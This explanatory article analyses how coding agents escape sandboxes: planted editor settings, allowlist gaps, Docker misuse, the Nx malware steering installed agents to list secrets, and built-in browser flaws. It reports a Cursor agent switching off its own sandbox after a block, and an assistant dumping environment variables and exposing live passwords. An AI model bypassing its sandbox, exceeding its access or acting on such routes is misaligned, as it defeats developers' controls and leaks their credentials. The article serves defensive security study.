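Suppose the developer with the failing test has the project open in an editor while the agent works. The agent runs the test inside the sandbox and edits files in the workspace, as it is allowed to do. The editor runs outside the sandbox, where it looks for the right version of Python, checks the project's Git status and loads its build tasks, often automatically. If the agent wrote one of the files that determine what the editor runs, it has in effect chosen a command that runs with the developer's permissions.

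Project files have specified how to build and test software for years, but people used to write them, and colleagues usually reviewed them. The flaws that let code run before Claude Code's trust prompt involved settings that came with a stranger's project. An agent can write such settings hours after the developer has trusted the folder, so a prompt at the start doesn't protect against them.

A sandbox still gives some protection when the agent inside it can write the future inputs of other systems. It blocks the direct routes to the SSH key and the network, and a planted file does nothing until a program on the host acts on it. Pillar therefore goes too far in concluding that such an agent "was never sandboxed in the first place". How much protection remains depends on what else the developer has running, which the maker of the sandbox can't know.

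### Four classes of failure

Pillar groups its seven findings into four classes:

| Class of failure | Products affected | Status according to Pillar in July |
|---|---|---|
| A list of forbidden operations with gaps in it | Antigravity | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Project settings that act as code | Cursor (three flaws), Antigravity (one) | Cursor fixed all three; Google lowered the severity of the other |
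| Commands trusted by name | Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.95.0 |
| A privileged background service | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fixed, with one status given for all three products |

The four flaws involving project settings match Pillar's description of a file that the host later runs. In the other three, the agent got past its limits more directly.

**Lists of forbidden operations.** Antigravity confined commands on macOS with a Seatbelt policy that allowed everything it didn't forbid, including some operating system features that let code run outside the sandbox. Whoever writes a list of forbidden operations has to think of every local service and every way of starting a program, then check again when Apple changes the system. An agent also makes gaps easier to find, because it can try one approach after another.

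The solution is to deny all operations by default and permit only those the work requires. If a required operation is left off the permitted list, the build breaks and the developer notices, whereas a dangerous operation left off a list of forbidden ones may stay allowed for years without anyone noticing. The drawback is that many builds break, and OpenAI has found that frustrated users respond to strict limits by turning them off.

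**Project settings that act as code.** In one Cursor flaw, the agent could alter a program inside the project that the editor's Python extension then ran outside the sandbox. In another, Cursor ran a hook from settings that the agent could write. A third arose because the sandbox recognised sensitive Git data by its path and missed it when it was stored elsewhere. In Antigravity, the editor later ran a task that the agent had defined.

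Cohen and colleagues recommend treating any setting that can start a program as sensitive and asking the user before an agent creates or changes one. If a vendor does this by listing protected files, that list has the same weakness as other lists of forbidden things. Their stronger recommendation is to run the editor's helper programs, where possible, under the same restrictions as the agent's commands. It then matters much less which file started the program. But an extension confined this way may lose access to tools it needs elsewhere on the laptop.

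**Commands trusted by name.** Codex kept a list of commands that it treated as safe and ran without approval. One of them appeared only to read information but could do more when called in certain ways. A command's arguments, the folder it runs in and the settings it loads can all change its effect.

The policy therefore has to account for the whole command and its possible side effects. That is a lot of work for a program with as many options as Git, and vendors will sometimes get it wrong. It would be safer to separate permission to run without a prompt from permission to run outside the sandbox, so that a command wrongly judged harmless would still run inside the sandbox and do less damage.

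**Privileged background services.** Docker's background service starts containers for other programs on the computer. In Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, a sandboxed agent could use this service to do work that its own processes could not, because the service was already running outside the sandbox and its limits.

An agent should have no access to such services unless the task needs one. If the failing test needs Docker, the developer can give the agent a separate copy inside its own virtual machine, as Docker Sandboxes does. Any container the agent starts then stays inside the boundary. Pillar warns that databases, package managers and cloud command-line programs can create the same problem, so a vendor can't solve it by blocking Docker alone.

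### Why Google rated two flaws as hard to exploit

Cursor fixed two of its three settings flaws in version 3.0.0, and one of them is publicly listed as CVE-2026-48124. OpenAI paid Pillar a bounty for a high-severity bug. Google classified both Antigravity reports as valid vulnerabilities but lowered their severity because it considered them hard to exploit. It said exploiting the Seatbelt flaw would require social engineering or a developer who trusted a repository containing a planted instruction. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* relays a report that Google did not patch either flaw.

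Google is right that the attack needs both a trusting developer and a model that follows the planted instruction, and that newer models follow few such instructions. But developers routinely open unfamiliar repositories, and the Cursor flaws also depended on prompt injection. The difficulty of an attack is a fair reason to fix another bug first, but a weak reason to leave a flaw open after its discoverers have described it publicly.

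Pillar sells software that records which files an agent wrote, which program outside the sandbox read them and whether that program then ran something. This gives it an interest in publicising the flaws, but the vendors' patches and the bounty are good evidence that they were real. Its prediction that thousands more will follow and its view that companies need to monitor this handover on every developer's machine deserve more caution.

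### Code that people copy, merge or deploy

A sandbox's limits belong to the environment, so they don't travel with the code. Pillar includes build systems among the places that trust an agent's output. The fix for the failing test could run in several places after it leaves the sandbox, with different credentials in each:

| What people do with the code | Where it then runs | What it may be able to use |
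|---|---|---|
| Copy it into a terminal | The developer's laptop | The developer's own keys and logins |
| Propose or merge it | A build server, which tests each change | Tokens for repositories, packages and deployment |
| Deploy it | The company's production servers | The application's database passwords and service keys |

GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked credentials, analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in which malicious packages searched the machines that installed them. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines, at least 3,760 of which still worked. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Build servers made up 59% of the machines. The attack didn't depend on a coding agent, but generated code that runs on a build server may be able to reach the same secrets.

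Generated code can cause harm without being malicious. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 33,000 pull requests by coding agents and identified 675 that concerned security. The recurring weaknesses these introduced included injection flaws, which let a user's input act as a command, and path traversal, which lets a user reach files outside the intended folder. Path traversal might expose a few test files in the sandbox, but on a production server it might expose customers' documents or the database password.

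All 675 pull requests concerned security, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary code. But they show why a team shouldn't count a successful run in the sandbox as a security test. The run succeeds if the code does what the developer asked, and it may not include the input that an attacker would send.

### Secrets in public repositories

Code that leaves the sandbox can also contain a hardcoded secret, which is a key or password written directly into a file. If someone uploads that file to a public repository, anyone can copy the secret and use it from their own computer.

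GitGuardian found 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of public commits grew faster, by about 43%, to 1.94 billion, so the rate fell by about 6%, to roughly 15 secrets per thousand commits. The increase in leaks in these totals therefore reflects more commits.

The totals also depend heavily on who is counting. GitHub reported 39 million secret leaks for 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) gives GitGuardian's first figure for that year as 23.8 million, but GitGuardian now reports about 21 million after reprocessing its old data with a better filter for false alarms.

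Many detected secrets are harmless. GitHub examined more than 20,000 alerts in its own repositories and found that about 18,000 came from five repositories. The secrets in those 18,000 alerts were all inactive, and included deactivated credentials and fakes made for testing.

A count of credentials that still work is more useful. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a scan of the files in 224 million public repositories as of August 2025. When the company, which makes a secret scanner, tested the credentials in July 2026, 543,699 still worked. Half had been public for more than 784 days. Truffle Security found more working credentials per million files for 2025 than for any earlier year, but some of that rise may be because owners have had less time to revoke recent leaks.

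Developers were leaking secrets in code before coding agents existed. In 2019, *How Bad Can It Git* reported leaked secrets in more than 100,000 repositories, although it searched only for private keys and the keys of 11 major platforms.

### Do coding agents leak more?

GitGuardian found that 3.2% of the commits that named Claude Code as a co-author in 2025 contained a leaked secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, restates this as a claim that AI tools "doubled the rate" of leaks. GitGuardian's data don't show that the tools caused the difference.

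One reason for doubt is that, from April onwards, commits made with Claude Code had about twice as many lines as others. A commit with twice the lines and twice the chance of containing a secret has about the same rate per line, so a developer who wrote that much code by hand might have leaked secrets just as often.

The people and projects probably differed as well. Someone using a coding agent in early 2025 was probably more likely than average to be building an AI application, which needs keys for several outside services. New programmers may have used agents more than experienced ones did. The comparison also relies on a label that some agent-written commits may lack, so the "human" group includes an unknown amount of AI-written work.

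The gap also closed during the year. Claude Code commits peaked at 31 secrets per thousand commits in August, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 per thousand by December, level with everyone else. GitGuardian links the fall to Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. Better models may well have helped, but the number of Claude Code commits rose from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, so the users at the end of the year were a very different group. According to one passage in the report, commit sizes had also evened out by then, but another describes Claude Code's commits as still consistently larger.

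The figures also don't quite fit together. An average of 3.2% for the year is hard to reconcile with a monthly peak of 31 secrets per thousand commits, or 3.1%, especially since the rate in the busiest month was far lower. GitGuardian may have used different filters for the two calculations. The data support no claim more precise than "about twice the rate for part of 2025", and they don't cover the models that developers use in late 2026.

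To measure the agent's own effect, researchers would have to compare similar developers doing similar work with and without an agent. GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as "a simple tool failure", since a person decides what to accept and upload. That is true, but a tool can still make a mistake more likely.

Some leaks are more clearly linked to the tools. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Popular setup guides show users how to put a key directly in such a file. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) describes a different route, investigated by the security firm Apiiro, which found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories and linked them to Claude Code's "don't ask again" approvals. A saved approval that includes the full command also includes any password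 in that command. The number is far smaller than GitGuardian's total, but a feature of the product itself helped cause these leaks.

### Whether review can catch the problem

Review comes too late for some of the flaws Pillar found, because the editor may act on a file moments after the agent saves it, before the developer has looked at the changes. Teams can still use review to stop bad code before they merge it, provided their build server doesn't first run the proposed change with valuable credentials.

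Human reviewers also miss security flaws. An engineer interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) considered hardcoded keys one of the clearest signs of insecure code, but said they were easy to overlook when reading AI-generated code quickly. One interview can't show how often this happens, but it is consistent with Anthropic's finding that people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. GitGuardian's advice to give larger AI-generated changes more attention is sensible, but the extra review time reduces the speed advantage of using an agent.

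Reading a well-written description of a change does not replace reading the code. Rabbi and colleagues found that the quality of an agent's commit messages had little effect on whether maintainers accepted a change or how long they took. Earlier studies of human contributors had found that message quality did matter. Reviewers may have disregarded the agents' messages, or the messages may have been too uniformly polished to help.

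At Anthropic, people still take part in reviews and approvals alongside agents. An automated reviewer can check every line for a known kind of flaw without getting tired. But a person who knows the project is better able to notice that the agent made a failing test pass by removing the behaviour the test was supposed to check.

### What provenance records can prove

A provenance record shows where a file or change came from. Cohen and colleagues want products to distinguish files the user wrote from those that came with the repository or that an agent created. An editor could then refuse to run an agent's new build task until the developer approved it. For this to work, the record has to stay with the file when someone moves or copies it, and the agent must not be able to change the record.

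Most public records of AI authorship are much weaker. They consist of a line in the commit message that names the tool as co-author. Someone can remove the line, and commits with code that a developer pasted in from a chat may never have had one.

*A Year of AI Disclosure in Critical Packages* (2026) found that the share of commits declaring AI assistance in the open-source packages it covers rose from 0.08% in August 2025 to 4.92% the following July. The share with an agent as the named author barely changed overall, from 0.40% to 0.41%. The jump in February and March came from Claude Code's co-author lines. More developers were probably using the tool, but the count would also rise if more of them kept the line. Because developers can remove the line, 4.92% is best read as a minimum for the share of commits made with AI assistance.

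If investigators find a flaw in one agent's work, they can use records like these to search for its other commits. But *Agent Authenticator* (2026) identifies missing attribution, where nothing connects an action to the person who authorised it, as one of four recurring failures in incidents involving agents and developer credentials. A co-author line doesn't solve that problem, because it doesn't prove who approved the change. It also doesn't show whether the code is safe.

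### Secret scanning and its gaps

A secret scanner searches files for text that looks like a credential. The best time to run it is before the code leaves the developer's computer. In May, GitHub (2026) gave coding agents a tool for scanning their changes before a commit. The tool only helps if the agent or the developer runs it.

GitHub's push protection blocks uploads that contain a credential it can detect, unless the developer overrides the block. It has been on by default for public repositories since February 2024. Truffle Security estimates that it roughly halves the rate at which detectable types of credential reach public code.

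GitHub's blocking was limited mainly by the types of credentials it covered. Of the credentials that still worked in July 2026, 51.8% were of types that the default settings would not have blocked. These included 51,067 MongoDB connection strings, which can contain a database password, and 33,343 Google API keys. GitHub deliberately doesn't block Google API keys because a scanner that checks only the format can't distinguish a key for Google's Gemini model, which can run up charges, from a map key that developers are supposed to put in public web pages.

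In October 2026, GitHub added an AI model to push protection to detect passwords (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push*). A model can use the surrounding code, which should help it detect credentials that have no fixed format. Truffle Security's files date from before this change, so they can't show how well it works.

Agents also put sensitive material in places that scanners weren't designed to search. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found that existing detectors don't cover credentials written into an agent's instructions or printed in a program's output, from which they enter the model's context. Other leaks, such as a picture of an unreleased product, contain no credentials, so a tool that looks for keys in text wouldn't block them. Ticong (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub*, reports that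 agents exposed more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations because they relied on public workarounds for sharing screenshots.

If a secret becomes public, its owner has to revoke it at the service that issued it. Deleting the file is not enough, because Git keeps old versions and someone may already have copied the secret. GitHub reports many leaked tokens to the companies that issued them, but according to Truffle Security it doesn't require those companies to revoke them. Of the leaked credentials that GitGuardian had confirmed as working in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Owners often hesitate to revoke a key because several systems use it, and replacing it could break them. Short-lived tokens avoid most of these problems.

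## Stolen keys and session cookies: the Nx attack and built-in browsers

In August 2025, attackers stole more than 2,000 secrets from developers' computers and build servers and published them in public repositories. They did it through Nx, a tool for building and testing JavaScript projects. Developers install Nx about six million times a week, according to *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for the Nx team.

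### The malicious Nx releases

The attack began in Nx's own repository. On 21 August the team added an automated check on pull requests. A flaw in the check let an outsider's text run as a command with access to the repository. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that the security researcher Adnan Khan pointed out the flaw publicly about six hours later. The team tried to withdraw the check the next day, but it remained accessible. On 24 August an attacker used it to steal the token Nx used to publish its packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code.

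Two days later the attackers used the token to publish malicious versions of Nx. These contained a script that npm runs automatically after installation, so installing the package was enough to run it. According to TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak*, the script looked for GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, environment variables, cryptocurrency wallets and the configuration files of AI tools. Docker reports that it exited on Windows without doing anything. On Mac and Linux machines it didn't have to bypass any protection, because the developer's account could already read all of this data.

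The script then used the developer's existing login to GitHub's command-line program to create a public repository under the developer's account and upload the stolen data there. The attackers could then download the data without running their own server, but anyone else who found the repository could download it too. The attackers also used stolen GitHub tokens to make some victims' private repositories public, which exposed secrets that had never been on the affected machine.

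The Nx team could tell the releases weren't its own because they lacked npm's provenance signature, a cryptographic record of the build system that produced a package. npm doesn't block unsigned packages, so the missing signature didn't stop anyone from installing them. Strumpflohner says the malicious versions were available for four hours, while Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, says just over five.

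### How the malware used installed coding agents

Kurmi, of the security company StepSecurity, calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools to search for and steal data. The script checked whether Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q was on the machine. If it found one, it started the agent in a mode that skips approval prompts and told it to list files that might contain secrets. According to Docker, the malware itself stole the data that the agent found.

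The malware started the agent from the developer's account, so the agent received the malware's instructions as an ordinary request from its user, and they didn't have to be hidden in a web page or a project file. Anthropic's phishing exercise exploited the same weakness, although there an employee pasted in the request. Approval prompts didn't help, because the malware controlled whether the agent showed any. The remaining obstacle was that the model might refuse to make the list.

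It is unclear how much the agents added to the theft. The script had its own scanner, and any program that can start an agent on a developer's account can also read that account's files directly, so a developer with no coding agent installed would still have lost the tokens stored in the usual places. Docker therefore goes too far in describing the modes that skip prompts as "the whole attack". But an agent may have found secrets in places the scanner didn't cover, and its searches may have looked less suspicious to security software than an unknown program's.

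Docker's advice to treat an installed agent as privileged automation is still sound, because the agent is already logged in to a paid model account and any program the developer runs can give it instructions.

### How many people lost secrets

GitGuardian, whose figures Docker cites, counted 2,349 different secrets in 1,079 repositories. More than 1,100 of them, nearly half, still worked when GitGuardian analysed them. TAG Security gives higher totals of over 1,400 repositories and 20,000 files. GitHub was taking the repositories offline during the counting, which may explain part of the difference.

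Neither source reports how many people were affected. One developer could have had several affected machines, and a build server's secrets may belong to a whole team. Safety found that most of the repositories belonged to individual developers, but some belonged to companies and several to universities.

These numbers are small for such a popular package. Six million installs a week is about 140,000 in an average four-hour period. Many of those installs probably fetched an older version that the project had pinned, and others ran on Windows or on servers with no GitHub login. The attackers were also active for only a few hours, and the same malware could have done far more damage in a package that nobody checked for a week.

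### Limits that would have stopped the Nx theft

Limiting which files the script could read would have been the most effective protection on the developer's machine. If the developer had installed Nx inside a container or virtual machine that held only the project, the script would have found no SSH key, wallet or GitHub login. Docker makes this argument for its own product, and it is correct as long as the installation happens in the sandbox. If the developer had sandboxed only the coding agent and installed packages in an ordinary terminal, the script could still have stolen those credentials.

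The default settings of today's agents would have helped less. A command that Claude Code or Codex runs in its sandbox can still read most of the disk, and the install needs a network connection. An allowlist would have stopped the upload to GitHub only if it excluded GitHub's domain, which many projects depend on.

Developers could also have avoided these particular packages by waiting a day before installing new versions, since the malicious ones disappeared within hours. But the same wait would delay security fixes by a day.

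To prevent a repeat, Nx no longer keeps a permanent npm token in its build system. The build system now proves its identity to npm for each release, and a person has to confirm the release with a second factor. Strumpflohner thinks the team's critical mistake was allowing anyone who gained access to the repository to publish to millions of users.

A later attack, in February 2026, also used a stored publishing token. The attacker released an unauthorised version of the command-line package of Cline, a coding agent best known as an editor extension. When developers updated, that version installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on their machines without their consent. OpenClaw has broad access to the machine it runs on, which gives an attacker more to use next. Installing Cline inside a virtual machine would have confined OpenClaw to that virtual machine.

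### Why a session cookie can be worth more than a password

Programs that a developer installs deliberately can also get at credentials, not just malware that searches for files, as in the Nx attack. The security firm LayerX found that any extension in the Cursor editor could read the API keys and session tokens that Cursor stored, whatever permissions the extension had. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* (2026), Cursor replied that users are responsible for deciding what to trust, and the problem was still unresolved on 28 April. That answer is weak because users can't judge an extension's access to their keys if the editor doesn't restrict it. Cursor could have prevented the exposure by storing each secret so that only the component that needs it can read it.

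A stolen session cookie can be more useful to a thief than a password. If a developer logs in to the company's cloud console with a password and a code from a phone, a thief who has the session cookie may be able to get in without either.

A stolen password can be more useful to a thief than a stolen session cookie, because the cookie expires while the password may work for years and on several sites. But changing the password doesn't necessarily end sessions that are already open, so a victim who does nothing else may leave a thief who has the cookie logged in.

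A service can mark a cookie so that scripts in a web page can't read it, but this doesn't stop a program that reads the browser's files. Some browsers encrypt those files. Google's Device Bound Session Credentials tie the session to a secret key on the computer, stored in its security chip where possible. The browser has to prove that it holds this key whenever it renews the cookie, so a copied cookie soon stops working on another machine. A service can also require the second factor again before a sensitive action, such as creating an access key.

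These measures mostly address theft. An agent working in the developer's own browser can act as the developer without seeing the cookie, because the browser attaches it automatically. A credential proxy leaves the same gap.

### What changes when an agent has a browser

Browsers keep websites apart with the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. An origin is roughly a site's address, including its domain and connection type. A script from one origin can't normally read pages or stored data from another. As the University of Washington explains, this is why someone can open an unsafe site in one tab while logged in to their bank in another.

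The policy restricts code in web pages but not the person using the browser, who can read a bank balance in one tab and type it into a form in the next. An agent that controls the browser can do the same. Suppose the developer asks it to look up the failing test's error in the company's bug tracker, and a comment there contains a planted instruction. The agent might open the developer's email, copy a message and paste it into a public form. The browser wouldn't block this, because no script has crossed between origins.

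Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) traces this to missing isolation between the agent and the user's data. It demonstrates data theft and what it calls session confusion in real products, and warns that an attacker who controls the agent can compromise any service the browser can reach. *Open Sesame!*, a commentary at aicentral, notes that browser agents inherit every logged-in session and says researchers had broken every browser agent they tested. That doesn't mean the attacks usually work, and newer models resist most planted instructions. But if a browser is logged in to ten services, one successful attack can expose all ten.

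### Flaws in five built-in browsers

Many coding tools now have a built-in browser so that the agent can preview a web application or read documentation. On 29 October 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published flaws in the browsers of five of them: Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Desktop and Microsoft's code editor VS Code. Forever uses the name EMBRACE for this pattern, in which vendors trust an embedded browser as if it were a real one.

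*Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) lists three rules that an ordinary browser enforces: a web page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser decides what the address bar shows. The vendors had loosened their built-in browsers to make them more useful to an agent, and each product's browser no longer enforced one of these rules.

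**Reading files.** In Codex, Claude Desktop and VS Code, a page stored on the laptop could read files anywhere on the disk and send them to an outside server. Codex didn't limit the page to particular folders. Claude Desktop and VS Code tried to limit it to its project folder, but the limit didn't cover everything the page could start. The victim had to click a link to the page, which the assistant might offer while setting up a stranger's project. Forever's test collected SSH keys, npm tokens and files containing environment settings.

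Spcnet.it's *EMBRACE* (2026) adds that an attacker could take cloud credentials and browsers' session databases in the same way. The data the researchers reported taking doesn't include session databases, so this is a possibility rather than a test result. A copied database might also be useless on its own if it is encrypted. The flaw is serious even without session databases, because it exposes SSH keys and npm tokens.

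**Running commands.** In Cursor, a web page could put hidden instructions into the agent's chat, and the user had to press only one key to approve them. Cursor's sandbox blocked the resulting command in Forever's test. The agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. This is the danger of letting an agent decide whether a failed command may run outside the sandbox. The attack didn't work with every model.

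**Faking the address.** A web page could choose the address that Copilot's built-in browser displayed. A fake login form could appear under GitHub's real address, and the agent received the false address too. An attacker could use this to steal a password without touching the laptop's files.

The vendors' responses differed widely:

| Product | Response | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
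| Cursor | Didn't reply to the report of 10 September | Fixed on 1 October, without a security notice |
| GitHub Copilot | Found and fixed the flaw before Forever reported it | Fixed in version 1.1.29 on 13 October |
| Claude Desktop | Anthropic declined Forever's report of 23 July, then accepted one that Noma Security filed a day later | No public confirmation of a fix |
| Codex | OpenAI didn't reply to the report of 27 July | Not fixed |
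| VS Code | Microsoft declined the report of 10 September | Not fixed |

*Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (Cornelißen, 2026) found no fix in the release notes that Microsoft and OpenAI had published that week. It points out that Forever sells software for monitoring AI agents, so Forever's report also serves as advertising. Cursor's and GitHub's fixes, and Anthropic's acceptance of Noma's report, show that at least three of the flaws were real.

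### Whether a trust prompt is enough

Microsoft and, at first, Anthropic argued that Workspace Trust, which asks users whether they trust a project's folder, protected them. Weizman told Zorz that everyone accepts the prompt because the tools are unusable otherwise, and that it "provides zero protection to the user".

The vendors have a reasonable point, because a trusted project can already contain build steps that run with the developer's permissions and could steal the same files without a browser. The browser flaw adds little risk for a developer who builds strangers' projects directly on the laptop.

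It adds much more for a developer who uses a sandbox. The sandbox may confine the build steps, while the built-in browser reads the disk and connects to the internet from outside it. Opening a report is also a different decision from running a program, and few people would expect that approving a prompt about one folder could expose the SSH key in another. Weizman's "zero" is too strong, since a cautious developer can still refuse the prompt, but a folder limit that worked would protect them much better.

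If that limit had covered everything a page could start, it would have stopped the file theft in all three products. Until the vendors enforce it, running the whole tool in a virtual machine without credentials gives the same protection. Cornelißen's simpler advice is to open unfamiliar local pages in an ordinary browser, which restricts them much more.

Cursor lacked a sandbox that the agent couldn't turn off, and Copilot lacked an address bar that a page couldn't change. Users can protect themselves against fake login forms by logging in only in their regular browser. A passkey would also help, because it works only with the site it belongs to and gives the user no password to type into the wrong page.

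### Limiting what an agent can do on a website

Separate browser profiles are one of the easiest protections to set up. Each profile has its own cookies, so a developer can create one for the agent and log in only to the bug tracker. If a planted comment tells the agent to open the developer's email, the agent gets a login page. It can still misuse the bug tracker, though. The agent's profile and the developer's are also usually on the same disk under the same user account, so a flaw that lets a web page read any file could expose both. Running the agent's browser under a separate user account or in a virtual machine would isolate the profiles better.

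Wiz's *Agentic Browser Security* found that by the end of 2025 the makers of browser agents had moved from simple approval requests to several layers of protection, including stronger isolation, training against attacks, and a second model that reviews the agent's actions. Most still relied on a person to approve risky steps, which brings back the problem of approval fatigue.

Limits on the type of data are less demanding for the user. Verdent, which makes coding tools, describes two such limits in Codex's Chrome extension. Codex has to ask each time before it reads the browsing history, and the user can't give permanent permission. The extension also has no access to local files unless the user turns it on. OpenAI didn't use that default in Codex's built-in browser, where it would have stopped a page from reading the disk.

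A finer limit would control what the agent may do on each site. *ceLLMate*, a 2025 paper by Meng, Feng and colleagues, proposes a browser extension to do this. The extension checks the requests that clicks produce rather than the clicks themselves, because the same click can mean different things on different pages. A map of each website links those requests to understandable actions, such as reading an issue or deleting a project. The website's owner sets basic rules, and a model chooses permissions to suit the user's task.

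For the failing test, the agent might get permission to read issues in the bug tracker but not to post comments or change account settings. A planted instruction could still mislead the agent, but the extension would block the forbidden request even though the developer's session allows it. The design requires somebody to write and update a map for every site, and the model may choose permissions that are too broad. Even with perfect rules, an agent that is allowed to read private issues and post to another site can leak what it reads.

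### Passwords exposed with no attacker involved

Credentials can also leak during ordinary work. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), published by the technology site TechRadar on 22 November 2026, describes an AI coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables and exposed live passwords. The article also mentions access tokens for a personnel system and says the assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions.

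The behaviour is plausible, and Goel's minimal agent did much the same in tests. A coding agent looking for one missing setting may easily request the whole list of settings.

The details of this case are much harder to check. The main evidence is the assistant's own account of what it did, and a model can describe its past actions incorrectly. Only the session logs could show which commands it ran and where the passwords went. TechRadar also tagged the article with NordLayer, a company that sells network security to businesses, so the case may have come from a firm with a product to promote. It is best treated as an illustration of a known weakness, not as evidence of how often agents expose passwords.

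Egress control would probably not have prevented such an exposure. When a command prints a password, the harness sends the password to the model's provider with the rest of the conversation, over a connection the agent needs to work. Conversation logs may also contain copies.

A warning given in one session is also unreliable protection, because it may not carry over to the next. Udinmwen similarly criticizes agents for lacking institutional memory. Keeping live passwords out of the agent's environment altogether would have prevented this loss. For a code review, the assistant probably needed only the names of the settings, which a sample file with fake values could have provided.

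## Research designs for confining coding agents

Vendors have mostly fixed the flaws described so far one at a time. Several research designs from 2026 try to prevent whole classes of them, and most assume that an attacker already controls the agent. Those designs must hold even if every prompt injection succeeds, so the success rate of injections matters much less.

### Approving a name and approving an object

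Suppose the agent working on the failing test asks to read a file called `config.txt`, and the developer agrees. If the project's author has made that file a symbolic link to `.env`, where the project keeps its database password, the operating system opens `.env` instead, and the agent gets a password the developer never agreed to share.

Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, traces many of the publicly disclosed flaws in coding agents to this gap between the name that someone checks and the object that takes effect later. It can open in five places:

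- **File paths.** A link can give a protected file a second name, and so can a change of capital letters on a Mac.
- **Commands.** A program on a list of safe commands may write files or start other programs when it receives certain options.
- **Repository settings.** Git reads settings from the folder it runs in, and some of them name programs for it to run.
- **Files for other tools.** An editor may recognise a Python environment by the files inside it, whatever the folder is called, and run a program from it outside the sandbox.
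- **Approvals.** An agent can get approval for a harmless file and then change what the file's name refers to.

Security researchers have known about the problem with paths for decades. Coding agents make it worse because a misled agent can create the deceptive names itself.

### A broker that checks the object

Commey's design, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), puts the entire agent, including its harness, in a kernel sandbox called a cell. From inside, the agent can't open the project's files, start other programs or use the network. It can only send signed requests to a broker outside the cell, which handles each one in the same order:

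1. It checks the signature, so that one agent can't pose as another or replay an old request.
2. It works out which object the request would affect, such as the file behind a path or the server and port behind a web address.
3. It applies the policy to that object, and either allows the request, refuses it or holds it for a person.
4. If a person has to decide, it shows them the object. The request for `config.txt` appears as a request to read `.env`.
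5. It carries out the action and checks that it has reached the object it authorised.
6. It records the result in a signed log, where it had already entered the decision before acting.

An approval covers one agent, one exact request and one object. It works once and expires after ten minutes. For a Git commit, it also covers the staged changes, so an agent can't get approval for a typo fix and then add a back door to the commit.

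Checking a command's options can't restrain an interpreter such as Python, so the broker starts every program in a second sandbox built from the same policy. Programs there can't access the network, start other programs or read files that would need a person's approval. The policy also protects files that other tools will run later, such as editor tasks and agent hooks.

### How the combinations of defences did

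Commey wrote 74 scripted attacks against a small Python project on a Mac and ran each one on five configurations. Scripts were a sensible choice because they test the defences separately from whether a model would follow a planted instruction. An attack counted as successful only if it reached its goal, such as getting a fake secret to a test server.

With no defences, all 74 attacks succeeded. The table compares three of the other configurations. The middle one has a command sandbox similar to those in today's products. Programs in it can read anywhere, but they can write only to the workspace and a temporary folder, and they have no network access.

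| Type of attack | Number | Succeeded against a tool allowlist | Succeeded against the allowlist with a command sandbox | Succeeded against ZTAC | Held for a person by ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or changing files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Planting files for other tools | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Using the network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forging or replaying requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
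| Misusing approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Acting directly, without the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **74** | **66** | **56** | **2** | **14** |

The comparison slightly favours ZTAC, because eleven of the attacks target request signing and approvals, which the simpler configurations don't have. But without those eleven, the allowlist with a command sandbox still fails to stop 45 of the remaining 63 attacks, while ZTAC fails to stop two.

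The command sandbox stopped none of the eight attacks that planted a file for another tool. Pillar Security found the same weakness in real products. Ten of the 74 attacks reproduce publicly disclosed incidents. The command sandbox stopped four of these ten, while ZTAC blocked seven and held the other three for human review.

The remaining configuration had the broker but no cell around the agent, so the agent could bypass the broker. Twelve attacks succeeded, including all ten in which the agent acted directly.

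Commey then tested 14 more configurations of ZTAC, each with one defence or a pair of overlapping defences removed. Removing the approval step had the largest effect, letting 18 more attacks succeed. Seven more succeeded when the second sandbox stopped enforcing the policy's file rules, and five more when the broker checked files by the names the agent had requested.

ZTAC therefore depends heavily on its reviewers, and in Anthropic's controlled study people approved most of the dangerous commands. If reviewers approved everything, about 20 of the 74 attacks would probably succeed, as they did when ZTAC ran without the approval step, which is still far fewer than 56.

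### The leaks that no configuration stopped

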